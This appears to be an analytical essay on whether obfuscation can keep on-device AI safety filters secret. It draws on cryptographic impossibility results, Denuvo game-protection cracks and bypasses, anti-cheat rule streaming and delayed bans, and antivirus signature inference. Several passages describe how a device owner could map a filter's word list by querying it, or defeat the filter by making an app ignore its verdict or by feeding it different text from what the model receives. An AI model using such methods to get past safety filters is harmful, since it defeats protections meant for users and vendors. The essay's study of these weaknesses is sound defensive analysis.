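Cryptographers have worked out much of what obfuscation can achieve in principle. The obfuscation in real products has no proof of security, so its value depends on how long it withstands people trying to defeat it. Video games provide good evidence on that.

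### A program as a sealed box

Ideally, the owner of an obfuscated program could learn nothing from its code that he couldn't learn by using it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, make this ideal precise, in work they first presented in 2001. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P), which has to meet three conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
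- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P, which means that its size and running time stay within some fixed power of the original's.
- O(P) is a virtual black box. Anything that someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out by running P on inputs of their choice and looking only at the results.

The third condition has a formal version. For every efficient attacker A, who holds the code, there must be an efficient simulator S, which can only send queries to P, such that

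|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|).

Here an output of 1 means "yes" to a yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether a filter's list contains the word "liberal". The superscript P means that the simulator can query the program, and the simulator's only other input is the program's size, |P|. The function α is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the program grows. Having the code therefore gives practically no advantage over querying the program in answering any yes-or-no question about it.

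A man-at-the-end attacker, who has full control of the phone, could learn no more about a filter obfuscated this well than a user who types sentences and sees which ones it blocks.

### Why no method works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Their argument starts with two small programs built around two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. (This α has nothing to do with the negligible function above.)

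Program C returns β if its input is α and k zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the obfuscated code of both programs can run D on C and will always get 1, without having to understand either program.

Someone who can only send queries gets nothing but zeros from C unless they guess α, and each guess has a 1 in 2^k chance of being right. They can't give C to D because they don't have C's code, and they can't write a substitute without knowing α and β. To them, C looks just like Z, a program that returns zeros for every input. Someone who has the code can tell the two apart by running D on it. D returns 1 for C. For Z, it returns 0 unless β is all zeros, which has a probability of 2^−k.

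Someone who has the code can therefore answer a yes-or-no question that they couldn't answer from queries alone. Better obfuscation doesn't help, because any obfuscated version of C must still behave as C does, and D depends only on that behavior.

The rest of the proof merges the two programs into one. For circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, this requires an extra construction using one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The result is a family of programs whose original code anyone can reconstruct from any program that does the same job, even though querying the programs reveals practically nothing about that code.

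The impossibility result still holds even if the obfuscator may run for an unlimited time, has to hide only a single bit, or may produce a program that occasionally gives a wrong answer. Under widely believed assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it also holds for circuits made of a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. Simple neural networks have much the same structure, so a vendor can't avoid this result just by using a small classifier.

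However, Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived", and nobody would write a safety filter that tests whether other programs contain its own secret. The theorem rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but leaves open whether one could work for a particular filter. Obfuscating most filters runs into a simpler obstacle.

### What queries reveal anyway

Virtual black-box obfuscation protects only what a user can't discover through queries. Barak and colleagues point out that if someone can learn a function exactly by querying it, obfuscating it perfectly is trivial. The vendor runs the learning procedure and ships the resulting program. This program contains only what a user could have found out through queries, so it satisfies even the strictest definition while keeping nothing secret.

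Suppose a filter blocks any message with too many exclamation marks, and the limit is one of 1,024 possible numbers. Each test message can halve the range, so ten messages are enough to find the limit, however well the vendor has hidden it in the code.

Working out which single words a filter blocks takes more queries but no more skill. Someone with a list of 200,000 words can submit them one at a time and note which are blocked. The same dictionary attack defeats hashed lists, so even perfect obfuscation couldn't hide single words any better than hashing does.

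Rules about combinations of words are harder to learn. The same list yields 40 billion ordered pairs, and checking them all at a thousand a second would take more than a year, though a reader would start with the likely ones.

The vendor also loses control over the number of queries when the filter moves to the phone. On its own server, a company can limit how many requests each customer sends and close the account of anyone who seems to be probing the filter. An owner who controls the phone can run the filter as often as the processor allows, and the vendor may never know. The filter is therefore easier to learn from queries on a phone than on a server, even if nobody can read the code.

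Someone studying a trained classifier seldom needs an exact copy, and the classifier may have too many weights to recover exactly from yes-or-no verdicts. To evade the filter, they need only one version of a text that passes, and a rough idea of what the classifier reacts to is often enough to find it. Outsiders have inferred antivirus signatures from verdicts in a similar way.

Perfect obfuscation would still hide everything that doesn't affect the verdicts, including the order of the checks, the names of categories, programmers' comments, and rules for features the vendor never switched on. If the filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked", it would also hide the score behind each verdict. These details matter more to an auditor who wants to know why a text was blocked than to someone trying to get one through.

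### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested weaker definitions that their proof does not rule out. Of these, cryptographers have pursued indistinguishability obfuscation the furthest. If any two programs are the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

For years, proposed methods of indistinguishability obfuscation relied on mathematical tools called multilinear maps, and other researchers kept finding attacks on them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020; final version 2021) gave a construction that doesn't need these maps. Its security follows from four assumptions of kinds that cryptographers had already studied. Two concern how hard it is to solve systems of linear equations with random errors added. Another concerns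 the mathematical groups behind some existing encryption schemes, and the last concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits.

This settled a major question in cryptography, provided the assumptions are true. It doesn't let a vendor hide a word list. That limit comes from the definition, not from a flaw in the construction.

Suppose two versions of a filter block the same 1,000 words, but one lists them alphabetically and the other sorts them by the date the vendor added them. The two behave identically, so indistinguishability obfuscation hides which version the vendor started from, and someone reading the obfuscated code learns nothing about the dates. But the definition covers only programs that behave the same, and a filter with a different list behaves differently, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the words themselves stay hidden.

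An obfuscator could satisfy the definition perfectly by replacing every program with the smallest program that computes the same function, choosing the first in a fixed order if several are equally small. Two equivalent programs would then come out identical, though the obfuscator would be far too slow to use. The smallest program for a word filter might well be a short loop with the word list next to it in plain text, so the list could remain exposed even though the definition was met.

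An indistinguishability obfuscator reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function, so if some way of writing the filter at that size hides the list, the obfuscated filter hides it too. Cryptographers have used this to hide secret keys, by designing programs in which they can replace the sensitive part of a key without noticeably changing what the program does. A vendor can't replace the entries of a word list unnoticed, because each entry changes what the filter blocks.

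Another obstacle is that the 2020 construction, which proved that such obfuscation can exist, needs far more computing resources than a phone has.

### Rules that almost never fire

Obfuscation can hide a rule if its triggers are so rare and unpredictable that queries reveal nothing. Cryptographers call a family of such functions evasive, meaning that any given input has a negligible chance of triggering a randomly chosen member. Program C belongs to such a family because it returns zeros for every input except one random string.

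If a function like this is badly written, anyone who opens the code can see the trigger, while someone who can only send queries keeps getting the same uninformative answer. An obfuscator that hides the trigger therefore protects something that queries wouldn't reveal. The earlier rule that an assistant mustn't repeat a company's random passwords is of this kind.

The proof about C and D shows that the exception is narrow. Obfuscation can protect a program like C on its own, but C becomes recognisable to anyone who also has D, which contains the same secrets. Later theoretical work shows that programs that respond to a single secret input can be obfuscated securely even when an attacker has other information, as long as that information is independent of the secret. A vendor that hides a rare trigger in one file should therefore make sure that no other file on the phone depends on that trigger.

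Few safety rules qualify, for the same reason that hashing rarely suits them. They have to trigger on things that people actually write, and a reader can try those. If the vendor loosens a rule to catch near matches, a reader also has more ways to trigger it by chance.

### What delay was worth to game publishers

For rules outside the exception, a vendor can only hope that obfuscation lasts long enough. The game industry has estimated how much money this kind of delay is worth.

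Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by Irdeto, sells software that stops people from altering a game to remove its copy protection. It combines obfuscated code with checks on the computer running the game. Crackers, who break such protection so that others can play without paying, have attacked it for more than a decade.

One game's copy protection was cracked within a day of release (Schneier 2017, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*), while other games' protection lasted for months. A commenter on Schneier's site argued that lasting only one day made the product commercially useless, since its purpose was to give the publisher a monopoly while the game was new.

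William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used this variation to estimate what the protection was worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. TweakTown quotes him as relying on the randomness in when crackers succeed, since he couldn't run the ideal experiment of removing the protection from different games on randomly chosen dates. If the date is largely a matter of luck, games that lost their protection early should otherwise resemble those that kept it.

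Publishers don't release weekly sales, so Volckmann used Steam reviews and player counts as proxies, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. He estimated that a publisher lost about 20% of its revenue if a game was cracked in the first week, about 5% if it was cracked after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives an average of 15% and a median of 20%.

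These estimates fit a simple curve in which the loss starts at 20% and halves every three weeks, falling to 5% after six weeks and a little over 1% after twelve. The table below gives the figures for a game that would have earned $10 million without piracy. The three-week row comes from the curve, not from Volckmann.

| Protection fails | Share of revenue lost | Money lost | Saved, compared with failure at launch |
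|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | $2 million | Nothing |
| After 3 weeks | about 10% | about $1 million | about $1 million |
| After 6 weeks | 5% | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| After 12 weeks | about 1% | about $100,000 | about $1.9 million |

The first six weeks of protection are worth $1.5 million, and the next six only about $400,000. According to heise online, Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after those twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain customers who strongly dislike it. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that companies such as Square Enix often remove the protection about half a year after release to save the licence fee.

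The estimate depends on how random the crack dates are. Crackers choose their targets, and if they start with the most popular games, the games cracked early may differ from those cracked late in ways that affect sales. Reviews and player counts are also only rough measures of sales. The pattern over time is still believable, because most people who badly want a new game buy it soon after it comes out. The study is relevant here because it measures the value of protection that everyone expects to fail.

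### Whether a safety rule has a launch window

A few weeks without a crack are valuable to a game publisher because the publisher keeps the money it makes in that time. A safety filter usually has no comparable period. People keep using the phone, and someone who wants to get a forbidden request past the filter can benefit from the list as much in the third year as in the first week.

Suppose an exposed list causes harm at a steady rate until the vendor replaces it with a substantially different one. If the vendor never does so during a phone's three-year life, six weeks of secrecy prevents about 4% of the harm that exposure on the first day would have caused, compared with about three quarters of the loss for a game. If the vendor replaces the rules every 13 weeks, six weeks of secrecy prevents 46% of the harm, but only if the old list is no help with the new one, and word lists don't change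 that much between versions.

Some rules lose their importance quickly. Google found that the average malicious website exists for less than ten minutes, so a rule about one such site needs to stay secret only briefly. Apple's "overrides list" holds terms that need blocking until the next version of a model, so some entries may matter for only a few months. A rule against a particular scam is useful until the scammers change their script. Obfuscation that lasts six weeks could protect rules like these for most or all of the time they matter.

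Obfuscation would make little difference for a list of slurs. The rate of harm may also be close to zero, since nobody has documented any harm from the exposure of GitHub's or Apple's lists. If so, even a long delay would be worth little. Vendors have published no estimates like Volckmann's for safety rules, so a company that pays for obfuscation is guessing what the delay is worth.

### Bypasses that left the code unread

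In late 2025, it became possible to play Denuvo-protected games without paying and without anyone having to take Denuvo's code apart. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* describes a bypass that uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. HotHardware explains that the hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's requests for information and returns false results, so its checks always pass. The protective code stays in the game, intact and still obfuscated.

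This was much easier than a full crack, which removes or disables the checks. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* reported on 31 March 2026 that pirated copies sometimes appeared within hours of a game's release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported that a bypassed copy of Capcom's *Pragmata* came out in April, two days before the game did. By the end of that month, members of a large piracy forum said they had cracked or bypassed every protected game except those for virtual-reality headsets.

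The bypass required users to switch off some of the security features of Windows and let software from pirates run with deep control over their computers. Later versions required less of this, but Tom's Hardware still considered the remaining risk significant.

Full cracks continued in the meantime but took longer. Outlook Respawn reports that a cracker known as voices38 needed just over a month for the first full crack of a 2026 title. InternetUA gives about a month for *Pragmata* as well. On Volckmann's figures, a month of working obfuscation should have saved that game's publisher well over half of what a first-day crack would cost. But the bypass was available before the first day, so the delay in the full crack saved very little.

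InternetUA lists *Mortal Kombat 1*, released in 2023, among six games that crackers broke within a single day in early September 2026. The forum's list of unbroken games was already empty in April, so a bypass for *Mortal Kombat 1* must have existed for at least four months by September. The protection had failed throughout that time, even though its inner workings remained as obscure as before.

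A safety filter can fail in the same way. An owner who controls the device may be able to make an app ignore the filter's result, or give the filter harmless text while the model receives something else, without learning which words are on the list. This doesn't matter much to a vendor that mainly fears a journalist will publish the list, but it defeats a vendor that wanted to stop that phone from producing certain text, even though the rules are still secret. The opposite happened with Apple's filters in 2025, when a researcher published the rules but the filters kept running on everyone else's devices.

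Volckmann's study ended in 2022, before hypervisor bypasses and before AI models were much help to reverse engineers. Its estimate of what a week of protection is worth may still hold for games. But a vendor can no longer assume that protection lasts as long as it takes someone to read the code.

### Online checks and a lawsuit

Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, said at the end of March that the company was preparing updated versions for the affected games and that these versions wouldn't slow the games down. According to PCGamesN, the company also ruled out moving its own software beneath the operating system, where the hypervisor runs.

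The first visible change was a server-based check. Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* reports that the publisher 2K and Denuvo added it to several games, including *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Each installation receives a token that expires after 14 days. The game then won't start until it connects to Denuvo's servers and receives a new one.

The bypass can't supply the token, because the token has to come from the server and the bypass only fakes answers on the player's own computer. Tom's Hardware notes that someone could still remove the code that requests the token, but only with a full crack. People must therefore do the slow work of understanding the code again, which restores some of the obfuscation's value.

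Much of the inconvenience falls on paying customers. A game may not start for someone travelling with a portable gaming computer, and nobody can renew a token if Denuvo's servers fail. Techdirt called the check-in requirement "annoying" in the headline of *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026). With a similar check on a phone's safety filter, an assistant would still work on an aeroplane, since one connection would cover two weeks. But the assistant would have to stop working for people who stay offline longer, including those who have never tried to alter anything.

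2K may no longer want to use Denuvo. In August, PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов* reported that *NBA 2K27* had come out without it, the first game in the series to do so for several years.

In September, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California. Van der Sar writes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the complaint covers 26 games and relies on the part of American copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Denuvo doesn't own the games, so it couldn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement. It also didn't know who the defendant was, so the complaint lists a Reddit account, a Discord identifier and seven Steam profiles that the company hoped would lead to a name.

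The lawsuit also affected people it didn't target. On 28 September, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group had shut down after a member mentioned the legal risk. Voices38 carried on. *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reported that in October the court allowed nine requests for data about the cracker, where Denuvo had originally asked for 46, and that new cracks kept appearing. On 28 November, *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that the requests had so far failed and that Denuvo now planned to try internet providers and cryptocurrency services.

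## Anti-cheat software: rules sent late and to chosen machines

Denuvo ships its protection inside the game, so crackers can study their copy for as long as they like. Anti-cheat software looks for cheating programs on online players' computers. It uses obfuscation too, but its makers can also keep rules on a server. They send these rules late or only to some players, and change them often. A man-at-the-end attacker can still read whatever reaches his machine, but at any one time he has only part of the rule set.

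The most popular cheats for shooting games are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. Both usually read the game's memory. Anti-cheat rules are mostly patterns found in known cheats and signs that someone has tampered with the game. A cheat developer who knows these rules can change the cheat to avoid detection.

### Rules that arrive during play

*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) examines four anti-cheat systems. One of them, BattlEye, has a few patterns built into the program on the player's computer. Its server sends most of the others during play, along with modules, small pieces of code that each run a particular scan. Another, Easy Anti-Cheat, downloads a new package every time a player starts a protected game.

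BattlEye's installed files therefore contain few of the patterns, and none that the company is still holding back. But streaming can't hide a module once it has arrived, because the player's computer has to run it. In 2019 Secret Club, a group of reverse engineers, reported that a recording of BattlEye's streamed modules had appeared on the internet. Such a recording covers only what the server sent to particular machines in a particular period, so outsiders have to keep playing and recording to stay up to date.

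### Rules for some players only

The server can also choose who receives a module. According to Dorner and Klausner, when BattlEye's software reports a suspected violation on a player's computer, the server sends extra scanning modules to that computer, and a ban doesn't necessarily follow at once. A player whose computer hasn't triggered such a report can record everything the server sends and still miss these extra modules.

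Secret Club's *BattlEye reverse engineer tracking* describes what looked like another kind of targeting in 2020. A member received an unfamiliar module on a computer that had reverse-engineering programs installed. A second computer, on the same network and with the same game account, didn't receive it. Other members of the group also received the module, and most of them had the same programs. A few classmates who let the member record their machines didn't receive it. This suggests that BattlEye sent the module because of the installed programs, but the comparison covered only a handful of computers.

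If that explanation is right, BattlEye hid the module from ordinary players and delivered it to the people best able to read it. This may have been a sensible way to watch cheat developers, but it did little to keep the module secret.

### Frequent changes

When a company changes its software often, what attackers learn from studying it goes out of date sooner. Collins and colleagues at the University of Birmingham monitored cheats for the shooter *The Finals* through two updates. Half of the cheats stopped working within a day of the first update. The second, a few days later, disabled five cheats for between two and seven days. Each update therefore gained the game's maker days, rather than the weeks Denuvo's customers hope for, but the maker can keep issuing updates for as long as people play the game.

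An update can break a cheat without adding a detection rule, by moving the data the cheat reads. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia at the Black Hat security conference, described a system that does this separately for each player. Everyone starts with the same copy of the game. The first time they run it, they receive a patch that moves data, reshuffles code and gives their copy its own decryption routines. More patches follow at fairly regular intervals. The cheat developer then has to make a version for every copy or write a cheat that can find the data itself, which is harder.

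Players can still study their own copies in full, but what they learn is less useful to anyone else. The same method wouldn't hide a list of forbidden phrases, because every phone has to block the same phrases however its files are arranged. The method might make it harder to distribute a program that switches the filter off.

### Bans that come later

A cheat developer who can't read the rules can still change one part of a cheat at a time and see whether the account gets banned. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez explains how Riot Games, the publisher of the shooter *Valorant*, tries to prevent this. Its anti-cheat system, Vanguard, often detects a cheater at once, but Riot waits before banning the account. A developer who has to try ten versions one after another would need less than a day if each ban came within an hour, but 20 weeks if each took two weeks. The developer also loses an account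 with every failed version and, if the company bans the computer too, has to replace or disguise the hardware.

Blocking a cheat can also reveal the rule that detected it. Riot Games' *dev vanguard x lol*, about the introduction of Vanguard to *League of Legends*, says Vanguard blocks cheating methods outright where it can. Where blocking would make a check too easy to study, Vanguard only records the cheat, and the server acts later. The delay hides which action led to the ban, but not the ban itself. It also doesn't protect any detection code on the player's computer from someone able to read it.

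Because of the delay, honest players lose to cheaters whom the company has already caught. Cheaters in *League of Legends* used to play more than 45 games before a ban. Riot Games' *dev vanguard x lol retrospective* reports that the figure fell to under ten and that most of the remaining delay was deliberate. Chavez announced a feature that would return the ranking points players had lost to a cheater.

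The secrecy also affects people who didn't cheat. Valve, which runs Steam and an anti-cheat system called VAC, won't tell banned players which program it detected because, according to Valve's *I've been VAC banned*, this information "would only benefit cheat developers". The company accepts no appeals, though it says it lifts bans it finds to be wrong. At Riot, according to Chavez, 4% of *Valorant* cheating bans are eventually reversed because someone else had taken over the account. If that rate held for all 3.6 million bans in the game's first four years, about 144,000 would be reversed. Owners of stolen accounts can at least point to the theft, but players banned by a faulty rule have little to argue with because nobody will tell them what the rule was.

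### The privacy objection and Valve's answer

An anti-cheat rule determines what the software looks for on a player's private computer, so when the rule is secret, the player may not know what the software is searching for. Secret Club objected that the module it had found could send whole driver files (software that runs a device such as a keyboard) to the game's server merely because their names contained a fairly common word. Such objections are harder to settle when the server sends rules only to chosen machines, because a player who finds nothing alarming on his own computer learns little about what the server sent to others.

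Valve faced a similar complaint in February 2014. Users had reverse-engineered VAC and found that it hashed entries in a computer's record of recently contacted internet addresses, and a rumour spread that Valve was collecting people's browsing histories. bit-tech's *Valve denies transmitting users' DNS cache* quotes a denial from Valve's head, Gabe Newell.

According to Newell, some paid cheats contacted a server to confirm that the customer had paid. VAC first looked for these cheats, and searched the address record for the cheat sellers' servers only if it found one. It then sent Valve hashes of only the matching entries. Techdirt's *Valve* (2014) reports Newell as saying that fewer than 0.1% of players' machines triggered the second check, that Valve was banning 570 people as a result, and that the check worked for 13 days before cheat sellers found a way around it.

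Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gabe Newell Responds To Valve Anti-Cheat Spying Rumours* reports that Newell would normally have kept such details secret and revealed them only because the check no longer worked. He suspected that some cheat developers were encouraging the rumours, since damaging trust in VAC might be cheaper than continuing to write code against it. He hoped the explanation would let players judge for themselves whether Valve was trustworthy. The explanation was good, but it covered a rule that had expired. For the rules still in use, players had to take Valve's word or rely on someone else to reverse-engineer the software, which was how the dispute had started.

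The objection has grown stronger as anti-cheat software has moved into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Dorner and Klausner scored their four systems on seven traits of rootkits, a kind of malware that hides deep in a computer. Vanguard and FACEIT reached the threshold of four for being rootkit-like. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat did not, so streaming secret rules is not enough to make a system rootkit-like on this scale.

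Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, cite a legal analysis which found that scanning beyond the game itself generally requires informed consent under EU privacy law, and that most games' privacy policies mention anti-cheat only vaguely. The review recommends clear public policies and independent audits. A company could do much of this without publishing any patterns. Disclosing that the software reads driver files would show cheat developers where it scans, but those who record the modules already know that.

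### What cheats cost

Despite all these measures, Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every one of the 11 games they tested, at $10 to $240 a month. (The 2025 talk gives $12 to $220.) They estimated the income of 80 cheat-selling sites at $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, multiplying each site's traffic by its average price and by the share of visitors who buy. The estimate's range comes entirely from that share, which they assumed to be between 0.7% and 4%, the usual range for online shops.

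One check suggests the estimate may be too low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one site sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, but the method behind the estimate would have given at most 3,699.

The team then measured how strong each game's defences were. Its 14 tests included altering the game's files, inserting code into the running game and loading unauthorised code into the kernel. It also spent 37 days following the status pages that nine sites use to show customers whether a cheat is working.

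| Game, strongest defence first | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average time cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from startup | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 69.8% |
| *Battlefield 2042* | Kernel | 87.7% |
| *Rainbow Six Siege* | Kernel | 83.3% |
| *The Finals* | Kernel | 83.4% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 73.8% |
| *Apex Legends* | Kernel | 77.2% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 72.4% |
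| *Counter-Strike 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 86.2% |
| *Team Fortress 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 100% (one cheat) |
| *Battlefield 1* | Almost nothing on the player's computer | 98% |

A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measures lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The strength of a game's defence had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of its cheats and −0.765 with the share of time those cheats worked. Price was almost uncorrelated with how many people played the game (−0.101). Stronger defences therefore seem to make cheating more expensive and less reliable, though 11 games is a small sample and several of them share an anti-cheat system.

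The reliability result is weaker than the single figure suggests, because it depends on the games at the two ends of the table. Among the six games in the middle, from *Battlefield 2042* to *Warzone*, cheats tended to work more of the time in the better-defended ones.

### Secrecy and deep access

These correlations aren't evidence that secret rules raise the price of cheats, because the tests hardly measured secrecy. The team counted a cheating attempt as prevented only if it failed immediately or the game reacted within the same session, so it could easily have missed delayed bans. For ethical reasons, the team didn't buy real cheats and run them in live games, so it couldn't test how well the systems recognise known cheats, which is what most streamed patterns are for.

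Deep access to the computer explains the results better. Cheat sellers need products that work on ordinary Windows computers, and Windows is meant to let only approved code into the kernel. Anti-cheat companies can get that approval, so a cheat has to exploit some weakness to overcome their advantage. The two strongest defences both ran in the kernel. However, *Overwatch 2* did well without kernel access, partly because it bans people for lighter offences and asks for a new phone number with each account. *Warzone*'s system ran in the kernel but detected none of the tests carried out there.

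Dorner and Klausner write that many sources reveal BattlEye's inner workings, and that Easy Anti-Cheat is considerably harder to reverse-engineer. Yet *Rainbow Six Siege*, which uses BattlEye, ranked above *The Finals* and *Apex Legends*, which use Easy Anti-Cheat. It was also the only game for which no monitored cheat kept working for all 37 days. This rough comparison shows that a system can work fairly well even after outsiders have learned much about it. It doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because cheats for *Apex Legends* worked slightly less of the time on average than those for *Siege*.

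Riot now relies more on requirements that anyone can read. Koskinas, in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, writes that AI coding agents have multiplied the number of cheats, many of them unique to one user, which makes a list of known cheats less useful. Riot therefore concentrates on the ways cheats get into the kernel. Players whose computers meet published security requirements no longer have to run Vanguard from startup. On those computers, Windows records every driver loaded, and a security chip protects the record from alteration. Cheaters can read how this protection works but still have to defeat it, as Kerckhoffs wanted. Riot keeps its other detection methods secret. According to Koskinas, cheaters affect about 0.7% of ranked matches on PC.

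### What an offline filter lacks

Valve's *Anti-Cheat Integration*, a guide for game developers, says that a ban works only because the game's server turns the banned player away, and that it "does nothing for single player games". An AI assistant that runs offline is like a single-player game, because its user needs neither a server's permission nor other people to keep using it.

A game's server can also withhold information. Valve advises developers to send a player's position to other players only when necessary, so that a cheat has less to reveal. This doesn't work for an offline model, because everything it needs to write an answer is already on the phone.

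Streaming and targeting rules also require a connection. A phone could fetch new rules whenever it was online, but its owner would have time to study them between connections. Sending special rules to chosen phones would strengthen the privacy objection, because those rules would examine what people write.

Delayed penalties are the hardest anti-cheat method to apply to on-device safety filters. Riot can let a cheater play a few more games and give the other players their points back afterwards. A filter has to refuse harmful text at once, because letting it through to hide the rule would defeat the filter's purpose. The user can then keep testing the filter with no account to lose. A vendor could attach penalties to an online account, but the phone would then have to report what its owner had typed, and vendors run these filters on the device largely to avoid that.

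## Antivirus signatures: rules read from files and inferred by testing

An antivirus program has to catch a dangerous file before anyone opens it, even on a computer with no internet connection. This makes it more like an offline AI filter than anti-cheat software is, since Riot can wait two weeks before acting against a cheater. Antivirus companies also send their rules to everyone who installs the product, including people who write viruses.

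### Signatures, behavioural rules and classifiers

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware (hostile software such as a virus). Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* that scanners mostly compare files with byte patterns or hashes. A byte pattern is one or more fixed sequences of bytes, sometimes with gaps between them, and can match a whole family of related viruses. A hash covers an entire file or a section of it, so each variation of a virus needs its own hash.

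A well-made signature describes something the malware needs to work. ClamAV, a free scanner whose signatures are public, recognises a virus called Virut by the short routine that decrypts the virus. The signature includes alternatives for the instructions that the virus's authors vary. But Wressnegger and colleagues found that many signatures match incidental material such as compressed data.

A behavioural rule describes what a program does rather than what its file contains. Palo Alto Networks (2019), which sells the security product Cortex XDR, defines its behavioural rules as based on attackers' techniques instead of traces that are easy to change. Such a rule might raise an alarm when an unfamiliar program tries to copy the computer's stored passwords. A learned classifier combines many features of a file into a single score.

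A product that makes its decisions on the customer's computer must keep at least part of its decision logic there, as Elze (2026) points out in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*. Sending every file to a server instead would raise the same problems of speed, privacy and offline use as it does for AI filters. The local logic also needs frequent updates, since almost a million new pieces of malware appear every day, according to an estimate cited in *AVLeak* (Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues, 2016).

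### Learning a signature without opening the database

One way to learn a scanner's signatures is to reverse-engineer it and read its database. This used to be slow, specialised work. Blackthorne and colleagues rank antivirus programs among the hardest software to reverse-engineer, because they are very large, use unusual file formats and resist the tools analysts rely on. Bulazel (2018) described methods developed over more than nine months of studying a single product, Windows Defender.

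The other way needs only the scanner and a virus it recognises. A researcher changes part of the virus and scans it again. If the alarm stops, the changed part belonged to the signature. Encrypting the database can't prevent this, because the researcher never opens it.

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) tried inferring signatures by testing three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Sophos) with eight viruses written in Visual Basic. If a virus has n statements and the signature uses k of them, the number of scans their method needs grows at most in proportion to k log n. For a 10-statement signature in a 1,000-statement virus, that is on the order of 100 scans, compared with 1,000 if each statement were tested separately.

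They published the results for four of the viruses, which gave 12 signatures across the three scanners. Five appeared to cover the whole virus. The other seven ranged from a single line to 23 statements.

The pair had also made between 31 and 5,592 disguised versions of each virus, for example by renaming variables or reordering instructions. The scanners missed 75–100% of the disguised versions when the signature covered the whole virus, and 5–85% when it was shorter. The researchers made these disguises at random, without using the signatures. Secrecy therefore didn't protect the scanners from evasion, although Christodorescu and Jha warned that an attacker who knows how a scanner detects a virus can choose a disguise more precisely.

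Blackthorne and colleagues used scanners' verdicts to learn how antivirus emulators differ from real computers. Many scanners run a suspicious program inside an emulator, an imitation computer where it can do no harm, and watch what it does. Malware that recognises the emulator can behave harmlessly until the scan ends. The team found hundreds of differences in the emulators of Kaspersky, AVG, VBA and Bitdefender, whose engine more than 20 other products used under licence. All four emulators, for example, had a fixed, made-up computer name.

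A scanner that reports only "malicious" or "harmless" reveals one bit of information per test. These scanners also named the malware they found, and the team used the names to learn much more from each scan. Their method was at least ten times as fast as earlier black-box methods. Similarly, an AI filter that tells users which category of harm a request fell into helps people whose harmless requests were blocked, but it also gives more information to anyone mapping the rules.

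### How much testing recovers

Wressnegger and colleagues automated the inference of signatures and applied it to ClamAV and four unnamed commercial scanners. They used 9,969 malware samples that all five scanners detected. ClamAV's real signatures are public, so they could check the method against them. About half of the byte patterns they inferred for ClamAV were almost perfect, and three quarters differed from the originals by at most 4%.

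| Scanner | Inferred as byte patterns | Identified as hashes | Not recovered | Byte patterns that also triggered an alarm in harmless programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 28% | 71% | 1% | 95% |
| Commercial scanner A | 92% | Under 1% | 8% | 89% |
| Commercial scanner B | 13% | 62% | 25% | 94% |
| Commercial scanner C | 33% | 63% | 4% | 58% |
| Commercial scanner D | 60% | 30% | 10% | 23% |

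Across all five products, the method inferred 38% of the signatures as byte patterns, identified 54% as hashes and failed on 8%. ClamAV contributed the most signatures. For the four commercial scanners alone, the figures are 46%, 41% and 13%.

The results for the commercial scanners are less certain than those for ClamAV because the researchers had no original signatures to compare them with. The method also can't recover rules that depend on what a program does when it runs. But it needed no knowledge of how the scanners worked, so an attacker could use it on a new product without first spending months reverse-engineering it.

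### Forged matches

While writing their paper, Christodorescu and Jha saved a document with a table of the signatures they had recovered. The antivirus program on one of their computers identified the document as infected and quarantined it, although the file contained no working virus.

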